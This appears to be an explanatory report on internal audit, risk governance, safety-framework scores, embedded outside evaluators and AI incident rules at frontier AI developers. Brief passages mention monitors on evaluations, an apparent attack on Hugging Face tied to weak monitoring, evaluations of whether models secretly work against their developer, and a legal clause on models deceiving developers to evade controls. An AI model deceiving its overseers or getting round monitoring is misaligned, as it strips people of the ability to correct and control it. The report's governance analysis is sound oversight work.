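Suppose an AI developer requires a monitor to run during every evaluation. The evaluation team switches on the monitor before each test and responds to its alerts. A separate risk team tracks how many tests comply and can object when someone wants to skip monitoring to meet a deadline. Internal auditors then pick some tests at random and check whether each has a monitor log. If 10% of tests ran without a monitor, a sample of 30 has about a 96% chance of including at least one of them. The auditors should draw the sample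 from the computing records, because the evaluation team's own list may omit tests that nobody registered.

Internal auditors report their findings to the board, which matters most when executives already know about the problem. At OpenAI, top executives reportedly put speed first when two employees warned them about weak monitoring. A working internal audit team would probably have told the directors too. They might have made the same choice, but the whole leadership would then clearly have accepted the risk.

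In practice, the first and second lines are not always separate. Wells Fargo's divisional risk managers answered mainly to the head of the division they were supposed to challenge. At Anthropic, the Responsible Scaling Officer helps approve releases and also oversees the safety policy. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* could not establish whether the role belongs to the first line or the second.

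### The case for internal auditors, and its limits

Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, found no public evidence that any frontier developer had an internal audit team. Most directors work part-time and depend on executives for information. A chief risk officer can tell the board how large the risks are, and the head of internal audit can tell it how reliable that assessment is.

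Auditors can also find safety practices that do not work. Schuett suggests that they examine how a developer chooses its evaluations and sit in on meetings where researchers interpret the results. Developers have promised to pause if their safeguards are inadequate, but a pause is expensive, which gives everyone involved a reason to conclude that the safeguards are good enough. An auditor with no stake in the launch can check how they reached that conclusion.

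Schuett's third argument is that internal auditors can be a point of contact for employees who are afraid to speak up. An engineer whose research lead threatens to fire them could go to the auditors, who do not report to that lead and can take the matter to the board. Because the auditors work for the company, the engineer can also discuss secrets that would be dangerous to reveal outside it. Schuett concedes that handling such complaints is not a typical job for internal audit.

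Schuett also concedes three limits. Audits take up senior people's time and can delay a launch. OpenAI spent six months on safety work before releasing GPT-4, and Schuett thinks auditors would plausibly have found flaws in its methods, which could have delayed the release by weeks or months. Senior managers can compromise the auditors' independence by influencing them informally, so a company also needs outside checks. Finally, few people know both auditing and AI.

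The shortage of skills may be the hardest of these to fix, because a board cannot easily recognise a shallow audit. Wells Fargo's auditors approved most controls without asking why staff were cheating. An auditor at an AI developer could likewise confirm that every test had a monitor without checking whether the monitors detected problems.

*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three levels of audit that would catch different faults in the monitoring rule. At the governance level, auditors check who may grant exemptions and who is told about breaches. These audits cost the least and stay valid the longest. At the system level, auditors check that the monitor runs and that its alerts reach someone who responds. At the model level, they test whether safeguards such as the monitor recognise dangerous behaviour.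 These tests require scarce specialists, and the results go out of date quickly as models change.

An audit that checks only a company's governance can make the company look safer than it is. In 2017, the credit-reporting company Equifax had written policies and lists of its risks, but it left known software flaws unrepaired and attackers exploited them.

Auditors usually review high-risk areas once a year. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major AI models come out about every 110 days, so a developer could release three between audits. They suggest annual reviews for governance, more frequent ones for the riskiest areas, and automatic checks where possible. A program could check the monitoring rule every day by comparing the list of tests with the monitor's logs.

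Auditors also need interviews and incident records to judge whether staff follow a control as well as whether it is well designed. Access to a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained network, would let auditors test more but also give thieves another way to steal the model. Gomez and colleagues favour an employed head of audit who brings in outside specialists and can keep the most sensitive material inside the company. This is sensible, but it rests on auditing standards and experience in other industries, because no AI developer has published a trial of such a team.

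### Results at banks and other companies

*Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (Ellul and Yerramilli, 2013) used an index to measure the strength and independence of risk management at large US banking groups. The index included whether the chief risk officer was a senior executive and how that officer's pay compared with the chief executive's. Groups that scored higher before the 2008 financial crisis had fewer bad loans, a lower risk of extreme losses, and better returns during it. From 1995 to 2010, a higher score in one year was also associated with a lower risk of extreme losses the next.

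These results concern the second line, and they do not prove that a powerful risk officer prevents losses, because better-run firms may simply adopt more controls. Suppose that half of all banks are well run and have a 5% chance of a large loss, while the rest have a 15% chance. Suppose also that 80% of the well-run banks and 20% of the others appoint a strong risk officer, who has no effect on losses. Large losses will then hit 7% of the banks with a strong risk officer and 13% of those without one, so the officer will appear to cut the risk almost in half.

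Following the same bank over many years controls for differences between banks that never change, such as where they do business, but not for a change of leadership. A cautious new chief executive may promote the risk officer and also turn down bad loans, and in the data the effects of both decisions would look like the effect of the risk officer.

In *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, Stubben and Welch (2020) studied reports that employees made through hotlines run by one large provider. Companies with more internal reports later had fewer lawsuits and government fines, and paid out less, even though many reports might seem to be a sign of a badly behaved company. In a 2018 article about an earlier version of the study, they associated a substantial rise in reporting (one standard deviation) with about 7% fewer pending lawsuits and 20% less in settlements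 over three years.

All these companies had a hotline, so the study is about how much employees used it. A company could buy the same system and gain nothing if staff expect to be punished or ignored. Good management may again explain the result, because managers who listen to complaints probably also fix problems that nobody reports. Still, the result is a strong reason not to treat a low number of reports as good news.

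Schuett also cites studies that link internal audit with stronger controls and better fraud prevention. Companies choose whether to invest in audit, so the same doubt applies. An AI developer would find it even harder to measure the benefit, because serious AI incidents are few, while banks have thousands of loans that can go bad.

### What the safety frameworks promise

In December 2025, researchers at SaferAI published an assessment of 12 companies' *safety frameworks*, the policies in which developers describe how they will manage catastrophic risks. They scored each framework from 0 to 100% on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as nuclear power and aviation. Firm commitments scored higher than statements that a company "may" do something. One researcher scored the governance criteria, and two others reviewed all the scores for consistency.

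The median score for governance was 20%. A company that adopted the best provision on each point from its competitors would have scored 75%, so most developers could promise far more using provisions that already exist. The table gives the scores for five leading developers.

| Developer | Governance overall | Internal audit | Outside audit | Board risk committee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 49% | 25% | 75% | 25% |
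| OpenAI | 35% | 0% | 50% | 90% |
| xAI | 16% | 10% | 10% | 10% or less |
| Meta | 15% | 0% | 10% | 10% or less |
| Google DeepMind | 12% | 10% | 10% | 10% or less |

Seven of the 12 companies scored zero on internal audit. Microsoft scored highest, at 50%, because it places its framework under its existing audit procedures, though it does not say whether auditors examine the AI risks themselves. Anthropic scored high on outside audit, but its yearly review covers only whether staff follow the procedures, not whether the procedures work.

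Eight companies scored 10% or less on *risk culture*, meaning everyday habits of noticing and discussing danger. The chip maker NVIDIA led with 75%, partly for promising regular safety drills. Anthropic scored 90% on speaking up. Its staff can report breaches anonymously to the Responsible Scaling Officer, and the company promised a way to take complaints about that officer to the board. xAI scored 75% for its whistleblower protections, while OpenAI scored 25% because its framework did not promise to protect staff from retaliation.

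These scores measure published commitments, not practice. A company with good habits will score badly if its document is short, and a company can score well without keeping its promises. xAI, for example, had promised to share its test results but released Grok 4 without the usual report on them. OpenAI's 90% reflects a board committee's power to reverse management's decisions, whether or not the committee has ever used it. SaferAI also helped to write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came second on governance with 38%, so that score warrants some caution.

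Developers can also weaken their commitments. An earlier version of Google DeepMind's framework named three councils that reviewed its decisions, while the later one refers only to an "appropriate governance function", so outsiders cannot tell who decides. A 2026 revision of *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* notes that Anthropic adopted a new policy that February, dropping its commitment to pause unilaterally, and explained its reasons at length. The paper's scores do not cover the new policy.

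### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Someone working inside a company might be able to check whether staff follow its framework, which people who only read the framework cannot do. In October 2026, Anthropic gave six employees of METR, the nonprofit that had investigated the Hugging Face attack, office space, company computers and access to internal systems. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that they have roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk staff, except to customer data, legally privileged material and the design of Anthropic's models. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, the company withholds the design because the evaluators may also work for other companies.

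Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes about Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices. It can require redactions in narrow categories agreed in advance, but METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) explains. Cutting an embarrassing passage could therefore draw attention to it.

Sam Altman had promised employee-like access at OpenAI too. In November the company announced agreements with four organisations, on narrower terms.

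| Evaluator | What it examines | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and company practices | No customer data, privileged material or model design |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | One chapter of a risk report, on chemical and biological weapons | Needs Anthropic's approval to publish |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models secretly work against their developer, and whether safeguards would detect it | Four months, with staff whom OpenAI has approved |
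| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | One run, though a second assessment may follow |
| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks, with no publication of results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The inner workings of models during training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's own researchers |

The rules on Apollo's conversations with OpenAI staff matter most for finding organisational faults. If an employee who is not on the approved list contacts Apollo's evaluators, the evaluators must involve OpenAI before discussing anything of substance, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Apollo cannot publish what it learns from staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses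 to confirm something, Apollo may disclose the refusal.

Suppose an engineer told Apollo that on-call staff had known about a message board ten days before their leaders did. Apollo could publish this if it found the alert in the records. If the only evidence was a conversation, OpenAI could keep the finding out of the report, although readers might learn that OpenAI had declined to confirm something. The engineer might also hesitate to talk if OpenAI had to be involved first.

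None of OpenAI's evaluators can read Slack, the messaging service its staff use. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, argued that interviews with employees help evaluators find their blind spots. OpenAI told NPR, the US public radio network, that no standards yet exist for such work, that evaluators can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with evaluators. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks the four projects are worthwhile but points out that none of them checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices, which is the largest omission where organisational problems are concerned.

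Even short inspections can find faults. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that METR and Redwood Research found gaps in OpenAI's internal monitoring during a three-week review that began in July. OpenAI received a 61-page report, but only a broad summary was made public. The reviewers could not disclose what OpenAI had redacted and had not verified OpenAI's fixes. Both groups expected later reviews to be more open.

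Anthropic compares its arrangement to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks. Those examiners work for a government body that can order a bank to change, whereas METR works at Anthropic's invitation and can only publish its findings. According to CNA, both Anthropic and OpenAI sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, although Anthropic became more open as its talks went on. Both companies choose who evaluates them. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should hold no shares in the company they assess. That removes one conflict of interest, but an evaluator that wants to be invited back still has a reason to be lenient.

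### What California and the EU require

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, makes some of these practices compulsory. Large frontier developers must publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must describe the internal governance used to implement it and how the company manages catastrophic risks from using its models internally. The law does not require an internal audit team or specify who must approve a release.

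A developer can be fined up to $1 million for each violation, including a breach of its own framework, but *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* notes that it is unclear what would count as a breach. The rule also gives companies a reason to promise little, since a vague framework is harder to breach.

SB 53 requires large developers to let staff who work on serious risks report dangers anonymously. Developers must give the person who made the report monthly updates on any investigation, and pass reports to directors and senior officers at least every quarter. The law forbids retaliation against these employees, but its special protections do not cover people at outside testing firms such as Irregular. If OpenAI had had such a reporting channel before the Hugging Face attack and the two employees had used it, their warning about monitoring should have reached the board.

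The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but signing it is one way for a developer to show that it complies with the EU's AI Act. Meta declined to sign when the code came out in 2025. The code divides responsibility much as the three lines model does. Signatories must decide who is responsible for managing each serious risk, who supports and monitors that work, who gives assurance that it is adequate, and which board or similar body oversees it all. Gomez and colleagues point out that a company may still choose how to organise the assurance, and they propose internal audit. The code also treats protection from retaliation and yearly reminders of the whistleblower policy as signs of a healthy risk culture.

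The two sets of rules differ most on incidents:

| | SB 53 | EU code |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline for a first report | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Loss of control of a model | Reportable if it causes death or injury | Reportable if it causes serious harm of several kinds |
| Serious cyberattack by a model | No separate category | 5 days |
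| Analysis of causes | Short statement of what happened | Chain of events and root causes |

The attack on Hugging Face injured nobody, so it would not count as a loss of control under SB 53. It might count under another clause, which covers models that deceive their developer to get around its controls but excludes tests designed to provoke such behaviour. The attack would probably be a serious cybersecurity breach under the EU code.

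*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* noted that a draft of the code did not explain how to analyse root causes or what information to use. The choice of method affects whether a report identifies an organisational cause. For example, a report could accurately trace the Hugging Face attack to flaws in Artifactory but omit that responders advised on 27 June that the test did not need to stop.
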